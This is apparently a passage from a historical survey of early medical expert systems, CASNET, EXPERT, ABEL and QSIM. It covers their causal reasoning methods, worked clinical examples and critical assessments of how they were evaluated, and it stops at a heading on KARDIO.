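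$$w(s_i \mid s_j) = \frac{a_{ij}\, w(s_i)}{\sum_k a_{kj}\, w(s_k)}$$

The program used the weights to identify states that were likely but still undetermined, which helped it choose the next test. Only findings could confirm a state.

This small example network uses invented numbers. Raised pressure has two possible causes, a closed angle (link 0.8) and a clogged drain (link 0.6). Their starting weights are 0.1 and 0.4, because the clogged drain is more common. Raised pressure leads to cupping (link 0.5), and cupping leads to field loss (link 0.6). The threshold is 0.5.

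| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is 33 | A rule gives raised pressure 0.9 | Raised pressure confirmed |
| Forward to cupping | 0.5 × 1 | Weight 0.5 |
| Forward to field loss | 0.6 × 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
| Back to closed angle | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.24) | Weight 0.25 |
| Back to clogged drain | 0.24 / (0.08 + 0.24) | Weight 0.75 |
| The angle looks closed through a special lens | A rule gives closed angle 0.9 | Closed angle confirmed |
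| The optic nerve looks normal | A rule gives cupping −0.8 | Cupping denied; field loss falls to weight 0 |

The clogged drain was the better guess until someone looked at the angle, and the observation then settled the matter.

To make a diagnosis, the program searched for an initial cause whose pathways included as many confirmed states as possible without passing through a denied one. If some confirmed states were left over, it searched for another cause to cover them. Tables then matched the pattern of states to a named condition. In the illustration, a closed angle and raised pressure without cupping would match angle-closure glaucoma that has not yet damaged the nerve. Weiss and colleagues gave a real table entry, which classed a patient with raised pressure, an open angle and no field loss as a high-risk glaucoma suspect.

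CASNET did not allow a causal pathway to pass through a denied state. INTERNIST-1 lacked this check, and it attributed vomited blood to portal hypertension in a patient without varices. CASNET also handled time better. It stored the findings from every visit, measured how they had changed, and reconsidered the whole history each time, so it could withdraw an earlier diagnosis. For one patient, it recommended eye drops at the first visit. By the seventh, the cupping and field loss had progressed despite treatment, and it recommended surgery.

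### A case from the 1976 symposium

*Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* (Kulikowski and Weiss, 1982) includes the program's answer to a difficult case. Douglas Anderson, an ophthalmologist at the University of Miami, had chosen the case for a 1976 symposium on glaucoma. The patient, an 87-year-old man, had had pain and blurred vision in his right eye for two days. The pressure in that eye was 33 and the angle was closed, while the left eye had a pressure of 11 and an open angle.

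CASNET diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma. Because of the difference between the patient's two eyes, it also suggested an unusual cause, possibly ciliary block, in which the lens moves forward and can close the angle. A specialist on the symposium's panel raised the same possibility for the same reason. Anderson told the audience he had been sure the computer would miss this case.

The impressive answer is weak evidence for the causal network because the glaucoma experts had given the builders a rule linking unequal eyes to ciliary block. The program did not have to derive that connection from the mechanics of the eye.

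CASNET's treatment advice also had a flaw. It correctly recommended surgery on the iris, but it added miotics, drops that narrow the pupil. Miotics are the usual drug for angle closure, but they can bring on ciliary block, and if this patient had it, he needed drops with the opposite effect. CASNET rated ciliary block as too uncertain to act on, so it recommended the usual drug. The builders fixed this by adding a sentence about ciliary block to the advice. This was easy, but they had to think of it themselves, because CASNET stored which treatments suited which conditions and did not calculate what a drug would do inside the eye.

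### Why the builders chose glaucoma

Kulikowski and Weiss gave several reasons for choosing glaucoma. Known mechanisms explained most of what doctors saw in glaucoma patients and often determined the treatment. The disease is almost entirely confined to one organ with few parts, and it depends less on the rest of the body than diabetes or thyroid disease does. There were only a few major tests and fairly few treatments. Glaucoma also lasts for years, which made it useful for studying change over time. It was a leading cause of blindness, and specialists often saw it by referral.

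These are sensible reasons for choosing a first project, but most of them are also reasons to expect a causal model to work better in glaucoma than elsewhere. The main argument for causal models was that they could handle interacting diseases, and the Rutgers group had picked a field where other diseases seldom interfere. Success in glaucoma could show that a program can reason from mechanisms when they are known, but not that the method would work for a patient who has heart failure and kidney failure and takes four prescribed drugs.

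Weiss and colleagues wrote that inflammatory diseases inside the eye would have been a poor choice for a prototype, because their course was unpredictable and their mechanisms were poorly understood. Gaps in known physiology could therefore limit a causal model even within the eye, in addition to the difficulty of covering more organs. The group had also made small CASNET models of diabetes, anaemia and thyroid disease. They concluded that the approach was most valuable where doctors base decisions on mechanisms, and that other methods might be better where doctors rely mainly on experience.

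Even this narrow field needed a large model. The glaucoma program had more than 100 states, 400 tests, 75 classification tables and 200 statements about diagnosis and treatment. It also had to apply them to each eye and compare the two. INTERNIST-1 had roughly seven findings per disease, counting each finding once. The comparison is rough, because glaucoma is a family of diseases and CASNET also covered treatment, but it gives some idea of how much work the same depth would have taken across internal medicine.

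### How well it worked

The group began with 40 difficult cases. The program got some wrong at first, and the group improved the model until it diagnosed all 40 correctly. This showed that they could correct mistakes without spoiling earlier successes, which was hard to do in rule-based programs. The result doesn't measure accuracy on new patients, because the group had adjusted the model to fit these cases.

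The specialists who helped build CASNET later estimated that it reached reasonable and often sophisticated judgments in about 75% of difficult cases. Their involvement may have biased the estimate, and "reasonable" is a loose standard.

The 1976 symposium was a better test because the organisers entered the cases beforehand and nobody altered the program's conclusions. In almost all the cases, the program's list of alternatives included the panel's main interpretation. However, the panel's own opinions varied, and the program had several chances to match because it offered several alternatives. Anderson, who chose the angle-closure case, also joined the group of collaborating specialists that year.

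At an ophthalmologists' convention that followed, the group put the program on display and encouraged visitors to try it on their own difficult cases. Forty-four of them rated its clinical proficiency:

| Rating | Share | Ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25% | 11 |
| Very competent | 52% | 23 |
| Acceptably competent | 18% | 8 |
| Inadequate | 5% | 2 |

Altogether, 77% chose one of the top two ratings, which is good evidence that the program could impress specialists with cases its builders had never seen. But visitors who stop at a computer exhibit and fill in a form are probably keener on computers than most doctors. They also rated the program by their own opinion of each case, with no confirmed diagnosis or human consultant to compare it with. While 71% of them thought the program very applicable to glaucoma research, only 45% thought it very important to health care.

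In both cases rated "inadequate," a disease other than glaucoma was a significant part of the diagnosis, and the model did not include that disease. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but one would expect such failures from a program that covers one disease in one organ.

In 1978 Fumio Mizoguchi of the Tokyo University of Science ran CASNET on 12 complex cases from the records of a Japanese glaucoma specialist, Yoshiaki Kitazawa. The program substantially agreed with Kitazawa in 11. This was the most independent of the tests, since the cases and the judgments came from outside the American group. With only 12 cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The one case without substantial agreement was a patient with Harada's disease, an inflammatory disease more common in Japan than in the United States. Weiss and colleagues had thought inflammatory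 diseases unsuitable for a causal model.

None of these tests compared CASNET with a version that had the same rules but no causal links. They support the claim that the program gave good advice about glaucoma, but they don't show how much of that was due to the causal network and how much to the specialists' rules.

### Probability, time and the move to EXPERT

Szolovits and Pauker objected that CASNET's builders had used its links to represent both how probable one state is given another and how a disease progresses over time. They added that the formulas mixed probability with other methods and were hard to analyse.

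A single number cannot correctly describe the link from raised pressure to field loss at every stage unless the link also specifies a period. Suppose that 3% of untreated patients with raised pressure begin to lose vision each year. After one year 3% of them have field loss, after five years 14%, and after twelve years 31%. A value of 0.3 is about right for twelve years but ten times too high for one year.

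The same ambiguity arises when a finding is absent. If a link gives a probability, normal vision should count somewhat against the diagnosis, but if the link describes a stage the patient will reach later, normal vision may only mean that the disease is early. CASNET handled this sensibly for glaucoma because its tables listed the early stages as separate conditions, but experts had to write those entries. Bayesian networks later gave the links a consistent meaning as probabilities.

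The group's next system was EXPERT, a general tool for building consultation programs. Kulikowski and Weiss explained that purely causal reasoning had produced correct conclusions in glaucoma, but they needed a way to use experience where nobody knew the mechanism. Specialists also tended to state their knowledge as rules linking findings directly to diagnoses. CASNET could not use such rules because it could only reason through intermediate states, and its conclusions did not always match the experts'.

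EXPERT therefore reduced the layers to findings and hypotheses. A hypothesis could be a state, a disease or a treatment. Rules could infer one finding from another, or a hypothesis from findings or other hypotheses. The system still offered causal links and a classification of diseases, but model builders could decide how much to use them. Weiss and Kulikowski (1979) argued in *EXPERT* that explicit rules also made a program's behaviour easier to predict and correct than scoring formulas did. After each change to the rules, the system could rerun its stored cases and list every conclusion that had changed.

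The causal links might then matter little, as a sample session with a thyroid model shows. The imaginary patient had a very high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, and a test result that indicated too little thyroid hormone. A direct rule assigned a confidence of 0.95 to the diagnosis of an underactive thyroid. EXPERT also printed a contribution of zero from the causal links and the classification.

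The group's model for rheumatic diseases had about 100 rules and correctly diagnosed 131 of 139 complex cases (94%). It was right about all 42 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but only 15 of the 20 with primary Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the fingers turn white. The group had gone through six versions of the model in a year, and if it used some of the same cases to improve them, the 94% figure is probably too high for new patients. Still, a program that relied mainly on rules did well in a field where the mechanisms were much less clear than in glaucoma.

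Kulikowski and Weiss concluded that knowledge in most of the medical fields they had encountered was mainly empirical, with only fragments of causal theory. By then they were rewriting the glaucoma model in EXPERT as well.

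## Several levels of detail and summed causes: the ABEL program

Ramesh Patil wrote ABEL (Acid-Base and Electrolyte program) for his doctorate at MIT. Szolovits supervised the work, and Schwartz suggested the subject and taught Patil the physiology. The program dealt with disorders of the blood's acidity and salts, where two diseases often push the same measurement in opposite directions. Unlike CASNET, ABEL represented how much each cause contributes to an abnormality.

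Patil (1981), in *Causal Representation of Patient Illness for Electrolyte and Acid-Base Diagnosis*, objected to the way earlier programs handled conflicting evidence. When a finding did not fit a hypothesis, MYCIN, CASNET and INTERNIST-1 lowered a numerical score. An experienced doctor is more likely to ask why the finding does not fit, and may discover a second disease or a wrong assumption. To do the same, a program has to work out what its hypothesis predicts and how far the patient's findings differ from that prediction.

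### Acid, bicarbonate and potassium

Doctors measure the acidity of blood as pH, which is normally about 7.4 and falls as the blood becomes more acid. The body produces acid all the time. Bicarbonate in the blood neutralises much of it, the lungs remove carbon dioxide (which forms an acid in water), and the kidneys excrete the other acids and restore the bicarbonate. The pH depends on the balance between bicarbonate and carbon dioxide:

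$$\text{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.0301 \times p\text{CO}_2}$$

Here bicarbonate is in milliequivalents per litre (mEq/l), which are the same as millimoles per litre for bicarbonate and potassium. *p*CO₂ is the pressure of carbon dioxide in millimetres of mercury. A typical bicarbonate of 24 and *p*CO₂ of 40 give a pH of 7.40.

Most of the body's potassium is inside the cells. The blood contains only 4 to 5 mEq/l, so a fairly small loss, or a small shift into or out of the cells, can make the level abnormal.

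| Condition | Bicarbonate | pH | Blood potassium | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | Falls | Falls | Falls | The lost fluid is rich in bicarbonate and potassium |
| Vomiting | Rises | Rises | Falls | The patient loses stomach acid, and potassium as well |
| Shock | Falls | Falls | Tends to rise | Tissues short of blood produce acid, and the kidneys excrete less potassium |

Doctors call the acid disturbance in diarrhoea and shock metabolic acidosis, and the opposite disturbance in vomiting metabolic alkalosis.

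Patil chose this field partly because doctors understood the chemistry of the disturbances well but knew much less about many of the diseases that caused them. A program would therefore have to combine detailed physiology with simple associations. Many patients also had more than one disorder, and most practising doctors found such cases difficult.

### A causal account of one patient

ABEL's central structure was the patient-specific model, a causal account of everything known about one patient. It contained the findings, the pathophysiological states and diseases that might have caused them, and the links between them. If the facts allowed two explanations, ABEL built two models. Only whole models were treated as competing explanations, so a single model could include several diseases at once. Heart failure and an unrelated kidney infection, which the Present Illness Program treated as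 competing diagnoses, could both have been part of one model.

Each disease or state had a severity, a starting time and a duration. A causal link used these to calculate what the effect should look like. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1982), in *Modeling Knowledge of the Patient in Acid-Base and Electrolyte Disorders*, compared this with the usual single probability. An earlier program might record that diarrhoea causes metabolic acidosis with a probability of 0.7. A link in ABEL could instead represent that severe diarrhoea lasting more than two days causes moderately severe acidosis, or only mild acidosis if the patient has recently been given bicarbonate.

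The calculation worked in both directions. For example, one link connected the total potassium outside the cells to its concentration in the blood. With 14 litres of water, a total of 42 mEq gives a concentration of 3 mEq/l, and a blood test showing 3 mEq/l gives a total of 42 mEq. Patil acknowledged that some of these relations were definitions rather than causes.

A link in the general knowledge base meant only that one condition could cause another. For instance, low blood pressure can damage the kidneys, but a patient may have both problems for unrelated reasons. ABEL therefore had to determine for each patient whether the link applied.

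The design also included two kinds of noncausal link. Associational links connected conditions that occur together for poorly understood reasons, such as very low blood sodium and confusion. Grouping links connected findings that doctors recognise as a pattern. For example, very low sodium with low creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and normal bicarbonate strongly suggests that the body is producing too much of the hormone that makes it retain water.

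### Five levels of detail

ABEL described each patient at five levels, from the names of diseases down to movements of water and salts. The number five had no medical significance, and Patil chose it for engineering reasons. Three levels are enough to show how the descriptions differed:

| Level | How diarrhoea causes dehydration |
|---|---|
| Clinical | Diarrhoea causes dehydration |
| Intermediate | Diarrhoea causes a loss of fluid from the lower bowel, and this loss causes dehydration |
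| Physiological | The lost fluid contains water and sodium, and losing them reduces the volume of fluid outside the cells |

ABEL's several levels of detail were a response to the problem that had made Pople abandon his detailed causal network. The program could search for diseases at the clinical level, where the causal chains were short, and check the mechanism at the physiological level.

Short chains were also more reliable, because each causal link described what usually happens and a conclusion became less certain with every step. If each link holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five links holds 59% of the time. The knowledge base therefore contained direct links for some common chains, such as one from salmonellosis, a bowel infection, to low blood pressure.

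To keep the levels consistent, ABEL expanded a clinical description into physiology and summarised physiological results in clinical terms. Each summary was tied to one particular state at the level below, much as a city map can represent a neighbourhood by a landmark. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, followed the process for a patient with unexplained low potassium, when ABEL considers diarrhoea as the cause:

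1. At the clinical level, a link connects diarrhoea to low potassium. ABEL uses the potassium level to calculate how severe the diarrhoea would have to be.
2. At the intermediate level, this link becomes two: diarrhoea causes a loss of bowel fluid, and the loss of fluid causes low potassium.
3. At the physiological level, the bowel fluid carries potassium away, the total outside the cells falls, and so does the concentration in the blood. ABEL has already worked out the later steps from the blood test. It only has to add the link from bowel fluid to potassium loss, using an amount that fits.
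4. ABEL then works back up and marks the low potassium as explained at each level.

If the proposed cause contradicted the model at any level, ABEL did not add it.

### Adding up the causes

The operation that dealt with interacting diseases was component summation. ABEL represented each cause's share of an abnormality separately and then added the shares together. It could also subtract the known shares from the total to find what remained unexplained:

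$$\text{unexplained remainder} = \text{total change} - \text{sum of the known shares}$$

Fluid from the lower bowel contains 30 to 60 mEq of bicarbonate per litre, compared with 24 to 28 in the blood, and 30 to 40 mEq of potassium, compared with 4 to 5. A patient who loses 3 litres of this fluid therefore loses 90 to 180 mEq of bicarbonate and 90 to 120 mEq of potassium. A 70-kilogram man has roughly 350 mEq of bicarbonate in the about 14 litres of fluid outside his cells, so he would lose between a quarter and a half of that bicarbonate.

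Suppose blood tests imply that the patient has lost only 20 mEq of bicarbonate but 200 mEq of potassium. Both totals are invented, and the calculation ignores any correction by the kidneys.

| | Bicarbonate (mEq) | Potassium (mEq) |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | −20 | −200 |
| Share due to 3 litres of bowel fluid | −90 to −180 | −90 to −120 |
| Unexplained remainder | +70 to +160 | −80 to −110 |

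Something else must have added bicarbonate and removed potassium. Shock would do the opposite, but vomiting fits, because the blood gains one milliequivalent of bicarbonate for every milliequivalent of acid lost from the stomach. The part of the disturbance that diarrhoea does not explain therefore gives the program a description of the missing cause, including its approximate size. A program that only lowered the score for diarrhoea because the bicarbonate was nearly normal would lack this information.

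The estimate is rough, however. The upper limit for the missing bicarbonate is more than twice the lower limit because the composition of bowel fluid varies. A doctor is also unlikely to know that the patient lost exactly 3 litres.

When two causes contributed to an abnormal salt level, ABEL also assigned the combined abnormality a starting time and a confidence level. It used the earlier of the two causes' starting times and the lower of its confidence levels for the two contributions.

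#### Feedback

Component summation could also represent the body's own corrections. If diarrhoea lowers a patient's bicarbonate from 24 to 15 while the carbon dioxide stays at 40, the formula gives a pH of 7.20. The acid blood makes the patient breathe faster, which removes carbon dioxide. When the carbon dioxide falls to 30, the pH rises to 7.32.

A simple causal network has difficulty with this, because the low pH causes faster breathing, which in turn raises the pH. ABEL split the change in pH into a fall of 0.20 caused by the lost bicarbonate and a rise of 0.12 caused by the faster breathing. The net change was a fall of 0.08, so the blood was still too acidic, which continued to drive the fast breathing. The program described the state the body had reached but did not simulate how the pH changed from minute to minute.

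#### When effects do not add

ABEL's field was unusually suitable for the method because litres of water and milliequivalents of potassium can be added. It is less clear how to add breathlessness from heart failure to breathlessness from lung disease. Even in ABEL's field, one disease may change how the body responds to another. For example, if lung disease prevents the patient with diarrhoea from breathing faster, the pH stays at 7.20 instead of recovering to 7.32, even if the lung disease alone would have left it normal. The joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects. Patil and colleagues acknowledged in 1982 that combined effects might not be additive and could depend on the mechanisms involved. They assumed that some local rule could combine them, and left the problem for further study.

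### A patient with vomiting and salmonellosis

One of the two main examples in Patil's thesis was a patient who had been vomiting for two days and then developed salmonellosis, with diarrhoea. Patil chose the severities so that the two conditions' effects on acidity cancelled exactly. The patient's bicarbonate was 25, the carbon dioxide 39 and the pH 7.42, all normal. The only abnormal result was a potassium level of 2 mEq/l, less than half the usual.

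At first ABEL had only these blood results. It recorded moderately low potassium with no known cause and considered several explanations, including vomiting, salmonellosis, laxatives and drugs that increase urine flow.

Patil then told the program about the vomiting. This explained some of the missing potassium, but vomiting severe enough to do so should also have made the blood alkaline. Because the pH was normal, ABEL inferred that the shift towards alkaline blood was offset by an equal shift towards acid blood, which the vomiting did not explain. ABEL now had to find a cause that made the blood acid and lowered its potassium.

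When Patil added the salmonellosis, both gaps closed. The two diseases offset each other's effects on pH but reinforced each other's effects on potassium and dehydration. ABEL reported that it had accounted for all the findings.

The earlier programs could not divide a finding like this between diseases. According to Patil, once INTERNIST-1 had attributed the low potassium to one disease, it would not count any of it towards the other. The Present Illness Program would let one disease explain all the low potassium and still count all of it as evidence for the other. Neither program could check whether the first disease was severe enough to cause the whole deficit. The normal pH would have misled them further, because neither disease normally produces it. For ABEL, it was the best clue that vomiting was not the only cause.

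This case clearly demonstrates the advantage claimed in the argument from interacting diseases. But Patil designed it to suit the method and supplied both diseases, so it shows that ABEL could fit them together correctly, not that the program would have found salmonellosis in a real patient.

### Choosing what to ask

The thesis's other main example was a 40-year-old man whose only illness was salmonellosis. The program had to start from his blood tests, which showed a bicarbonate of 15, a carbon dioxide of 30 and a potassium of 3.

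ABEL used a standard chart of how the body responds to acid-base disturbances to list the combinations that could produce these values. It kept two possibilities. Either the patient had only metabolic acidosis, or he had been breathing too much for a long time and had recently begun to breathe too little. The program ranked the simpler explanation higher but built a model around each.

ABEL then extended the preferred model backwards to diseases that could account for what was still unexplained, and forwards to the findings each disease would produce. Three conditions of the bowel could explain both the acidosis and the low potassium: salmonellosis, a type of tumour, and the effects of an operation that diverts urine into the bowel. Kidney failure was also possible.

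ABEL chose questions that would help distinguish between these causes. It asked about dehydration and swelling because bowel disease tends to dehydrate a patient, while failing kidneys can make the body retain water. The user did not know, so ABEL asked for the creatinine level, which rises when dehydration reduces blood flow through the kidneys. The level was high, at 3 milligrams per 100 millilitres. The patient's blood pressure was low, as also expected with dehydration.

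INTERNIST-1 and the Present Illness Program re-evaluated their lists of diseases after every answer, which could make their questions jump between subjects. ABEL planned a group of questions around one problem and re-evaluated its models after finishing the group. A user could see the purpose of the group, and one surprising answer was less likely to change the line of questioning.

The designers also wanted ABEL to look for an "excuse" before it rejected a hypothesis. In an example from the 1982 chapter, a patient has either diarrhoea or acute kidney failure. The urine contains a lot of sodium, which points to kidney failure, but the blood potassium is slightly low, which points to diarrhoea. The program looks for something that could explain away one of the two results, instead of averaging the evidence. It finds that the patient has been vomiting, which accounts for the low potassium,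 so kidney failure becomes the better diagnosis.

In the salmonellosis session, most of the answers ABEL received were "unknown". When it ran out of useful questions, it asked whether it could assume salmonellosis. With that assumption, the simple model explained everything, while the competing model needed three acid-base disturbances and still left some things unexplained. But ABEL had no rule for confirming a disease. Patil could have added a threshold like MYCIN's, but he thought any value would be arbitrary and hard to explain. He intended to leave the decision to another part of the system, which would weigh the benefit of a more certain diagnosis against the cost and risk of further tests.

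### Explanations from the model

A doctor could ask ABEL why it requested a piece of information. When the user questioned the request for creatinine, the program traced the path in its model and replied that salmonellosis may cause dehydration, which may raise creatinine. MYCIN could display the rules it was using, but often not the medical reasons for them, because its authors had left those out when writing the rules.

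Patil turned the model into English using methods and some program code from William Swartout, another MIT researcher. Swartout had worked on explanations for a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. A second program wrote the advice program from a store of medical facts and principles, and could then use them to justify the advice. ABEL did not need to be generated this way because its patient-specific model already contained the reasons.

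The levels of detail let ABEL describe the same patient briefly or at length. For a man with diarrhoea, the clinical version was that the diarrhoea had caused acidosis and low potassium. The physiological version included the loss of bicarbonate, the faster breathing, the kidneys' response and the movement of potassium out of the cells. A general physician might want only the clinical version, while a kidney specialist could use the physiological one to check the reasoning.

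ABEL's English summaries were sometimes less accurate than the model behind them. In this patient, the acid blood drew potassium out of the cells and so made the shortage in the blood milder. An early summary correctly described the acidity as partly compensating for the low potassium, but the final one listed acidity and diarrhoea as causes of the low potassium. In the case of vomiting and salmonellosis, the program included "normal ph" among the causes of low potassium. A doctor who had only the printed text could reasonably have concluded that ABEL's model of the physiology was wrong, although the program had calculated the effects in the right direction.

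### What was built, and where it fell short

By 1982 the part of ABEL that built and revised patient-specific models was complete, and it could describe them in English. The diagnostic part was a simplified version of the design. Patil and colleagues reported that the computer's memory was too small to hold all the complete explanations they wanted to compare, and that this limit also delayed the more elaborate ways of choosing questions. They had only partly designed the treatment part.

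ABEL's diagnostic procedure also did not yet use some of the program's medical knowledge. For example, the knowledge base recorded which spaces in the body lie above others, so a program could in principle work out why fluid collects around the eyes of a patient who has been lying down and in the ankles of one who has been standing. Such anatomical knowledge would have helped INTERNIST-1, which could not determine which organ was pressing on the stomach.

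Patil and colleagues published a few worked examples of ABEL but no clinical trial. They reported no series of real patients, no count of correct diagnoses and no comparison with physicians. The evidence for ABEL's accuracy is therefore much weaker than for INTERNIST-1 or CASNET, which were both tested on difficult cases that their builders had not used in development. The examples do show that a program could divide an abnormality among several causes and keep the result consistent from physiology up to diagnosis.

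Patil and colleagues left open whether the method would work in a broader field. ABEL could list the possible acid-base disturbances from a few blood values, an advantage that most of medicine does not offer. The Present Illness Program had to start from symptoms, and could bring as many as half of its disorders into consideration. Patil and colleagues recognised that ABEL's advantage let them avoid some of the difficulties of forming the first hypotheses. They also found ABEL far more complex to design and build than their earlier programs, even though it covered a much smaller area than internal medicine.

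ABEL's builders later identified two faults in its reasoning. One was that any unexpected finding sent the program to its most detailed level, where reasoning took the most computation. Suppose the model predicts a potassium level of 3.0 and the laboratory reports 2.7. A doctor might ignore the difference, or remember that such patients often vomit as well. ABEL had to recalculate the gains and losses at the physiological level and then carry the changes back up through the other levels. The levels were meant to reserve detailed reasoning for difficult cases, but small discrepancies are common in ordinary ones. Recalculating added to the computation already needed to search through combinations of diseases.

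The other fault was that a mismatch did not show whether to refine a hypothesis or drop it. If a patient with suspected salmonellosis has less acidosis than expected, the infection may be milder than the program assumed, the patient may also have been vomiting, the laboratory may have made a mistake, or the diagnosis may be wrong. Component summation could calculate the size of the discrepancy, but it could not choose between these explanations. It could even make a wrong diagnosis fit the findings, because adding a second disease of the right severity can cancel almost any discrepancy. ABEL's bias toward simple explanations discouraged such additions, but a doctor would also want to know how common the second disease was.

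## Simulating an organ, and compiling the results into rules

ABEL calculated with litres and milliequivalents, but a doctor rarely knows how many litres of fluid a patient has lost. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at MIT, and the Tufts kidney specialist Jerome Kassirer looked for a way to reason about mechanisms without such numbers. A group in Ljubljana, then in Yugoslavia, worked on ABEL's other weakness, the time its detailed reasoning took. They ran a model of the heart in advance and turned the results into rules.

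### A kidney patient without swelling

In *Causal Reasoning in Medicine* (1984), Kuipers and Kassirer began by recording how doctors explain a mechanism. They interviewed medical school faculty, second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) and fourth-year students, but in the paper they analyse only one person, a second-year resident in internal medicine. They expected the faculty to be harder to study because long experience shortens a chain of reasoning to a single association, and an expert may then find it hard to put the steps into words.

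The resident read a one-page summary of a patient with nephrotic syndrome, thought aloud while making the diagnosis, and then answered probing questions. Nephrotic syndrome normally makes the face and legs swell, in these steps:

1. The diseased kidney leaks protein into the urine, so the blood contains less protein.
2. Protein helps to hold water in the blood vessels. With less of it, water moves into the tissues.
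3. The volume of plasma, the liquid part of the blood, falls.
4. The kidney responds by retaining salt, and water with it.
5. Much of this water also moves into the tissues, which swell.

This patient had no swelling, although the other signs and the laboratory results made the diagnosis clear. The patient had chosen a low-salt diet, so the kidney had little salt to retain.

The resident explained the mechanism almost entirely in terms of directions, such as low protein, decreased pressure, and fluid moving out more easily. Kuipers and Kassirer noticed that the resident described how the parts of the mechanism depend on one another ("protein draws water into the vessels") separately from what happens in the disease ("the protein is low, so water leaves"). They concluded that doctors probably store the structure of a mechanism apart from its behaviour, and they wrote a program that derives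 the behaviour from the structure.

The study was meant to suggest a design for a program, and one resident and one case can do that, but they are little evidence about doctors in general. The transcript also supports only part of the design. Kuipers and Kassirer added the rule that a flow gradually changes the amount of fluid in a place because the simulation would not work without it, but nothing the resident said corresponded to that rule. The resident's explanation covered only the starting state of the simulation. Kuipers and Kassirer suggested that people leave out the later steps because those steps are complicated to express, but the resident may simply have remembered that low protein leads to swelling.

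### Simulation without numbers

This work led to qualitative simulation, which Kuipers implemented in a program called QSIM. The method describes each quantity by where it lies relative to a few landmark values and by its direction of change. A landmark is a value that matters for the problem, such as zero, the normal level or the capacity of a container. With "normal" as the only landmark, a patient's blood pressure can be above, at or below normal, and rising, steady or falling, which gives nine possible descriptions.

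Equations connect the quantities, but some of them are deliberately vague. The model of fluid moving between the blood and the tissues includes these three:

$$\text{protein in blood} = \text{concentration} \times \text{fluid in blood}$$

$$\text{pull on water} = M^+(\text{concentration})$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\text{fluid in tissues}) = \text{net flow out of the blood}$$

The symbol *M*⁺ stands for any relation in which one quantity always rises when the other does. A doctor who knows that more protein means a stronger pull on water, but not how much stronger, can still write the second equation.

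To simulate nephrotic syndrome, Kuipers and Kassirer set the protein in the blood below normal and held it there. The program filled in everything else:

| Quantity | Healthy | Start | Next | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein in blood | Normal | Low | Low | Low |
| Pull of protein on water | Normal | Low, rising | Low, rising | Low, steady |
| Fluid in blood | Normal | Normal, falling | Low, falling | Low, steady |
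| Fluid in tissues | Normal | Normal, rising | High, rising | High, steady |
| Net flow out of the blood | Zero | Outward, slowing | Outward, slowing | Zero |

At the start, the blood has too little protein to hold the usual amount of water, so water flows out of the vessels. As it leaves, the remaining protein becomes more concentrated and pulls harder on the water, while the pressure pushing water out falls. Both changes slow the flow. The program concluded that the flow would stop before any other quantity returned to normal, so the patient ends up with too much fluid in the tissues and too little in the blood. The kidney responds to low blood volume, so this result can serve as the starting point for a separate model of the kidney.

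The equations do not distinguish causes from effects. In the first one, a loss of protein and a gain of fluid both lower the concentration, but the equation does not mark concentration as the effect. Kuipers (1993), in *Reasoning with Qualitative Models*, acknowledged that any causality in such models came from the person looking at them. In CASNET's network, by contrast, specialists had given every link a direction. Kuipers and Kassirer represented the cause of nephrotic syndrome by choosing which quantity to change and then hold fixed.

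### Two opposing causes, three outcomes

Without numbers, a program cannot tell which of two opposing influences is stronger. If a model of the patient with diarrhoea and kidney failure includes only the direction of each effect, the potassium may fall, stay the same or rise, and the program has to keep all three possibilities. Szolovits and Pauker used this kind of case to argue for mechanisms, but qualitative simulation could not give a definite answer to it without the sizes of the effects, which ABEL included.

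*Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001) gives a simple example with a water tank. Water flows in at a constant rate and drains out faster as the tank fills. The water may settle below the brim, settle exactly at it, or overflow. All three outcomes fit the description because it doesn't specify the size of the tank or the drain.

Each unresolved choice multiplies the number of possible outcomes. Five independent quantities that can each change in three directions have 243 (3⁵) combinations. Timing adds more possibilities, because when several quantities are each approaching a landmark, any one of them or any group of them together could reach it next. Three quantities give seven possibilities for the next event, and ten give 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1). The equations rule out many of these, and in small models they usually leave a manageable number. But in *Abstraction by Time-Scale in Qualitative Simulation*,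 Kuipers (1987) called the exponential growth an intrinsic problem of scale.

Kuipers (1986) proved that QSIM predicts every behaviour of any system that fits the equations, but also that any qualitative simulation will sometimes predict behaviours that no such system could produce. This makes the method better at rejecting a diagnosis than at confirming one. If the patient's course is not among the predictions, either the proposed mechanism or an observation must be wrong. A match is only weak evidence for the diagnosis when the list of predictions is long.

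Kuipers's 1987 remedy came from watching specialists, who deal with one bodily mechanism at a time. The kidney adjusts the body's water within minutes, through antidiuretic hormone, and its sodium over hours to days, through another hormone, aldosterone. A program following one mechanism can treat a slower one as constant and a faster one as instantaneous. Suppose that a healthy person starts drinking more water:

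1. The program simulates the water mechanism with the sodium held constant. The volume of water in the plasma rises and settles at a higher level.
2. It then moves to the sodium mechanism, which responds to the extra volume by excreting sodium. As the sodium falls, the program assumes that the water adjusts at once.
3. The volume of water returns to normal, but the plasma now contains less sodium than before, and at a lower concentration.

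This gives one prediction. With the same equations in a single model, the program produced an unmanageable number of branches.

The approach depends on the mechanisms having very different speeds, and Kuipers suspected that some systems could not be separated in this way. It had also covered little of the body. Kuipers started work on doctors' causal reasoning in 1978, and by 1987 the linked model contained three mechanisms: fluid exchange between blood and tissues, water balance and sodium balance. A physiology textbook that Kuipers cited showed eight mechanisms for controlling blood pressure alone. Using the model in diagnosis was still only planned.

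More information about size or time also reduces the branching. Kirby (1991) built a qualitative model of the heart's electrical system that branched explosively until it included how long its states last. By 2001, QSIM could use a range for a quantity whose exact value was unknown. Kuipers reported that newer methods had in principle removed the main sources of needless branching, although the set of predictions could still be large. A qualitative program therefore needs some of the same measurements as ABEL to decide between opposing causes.

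### KARDIO: running the heart in advance

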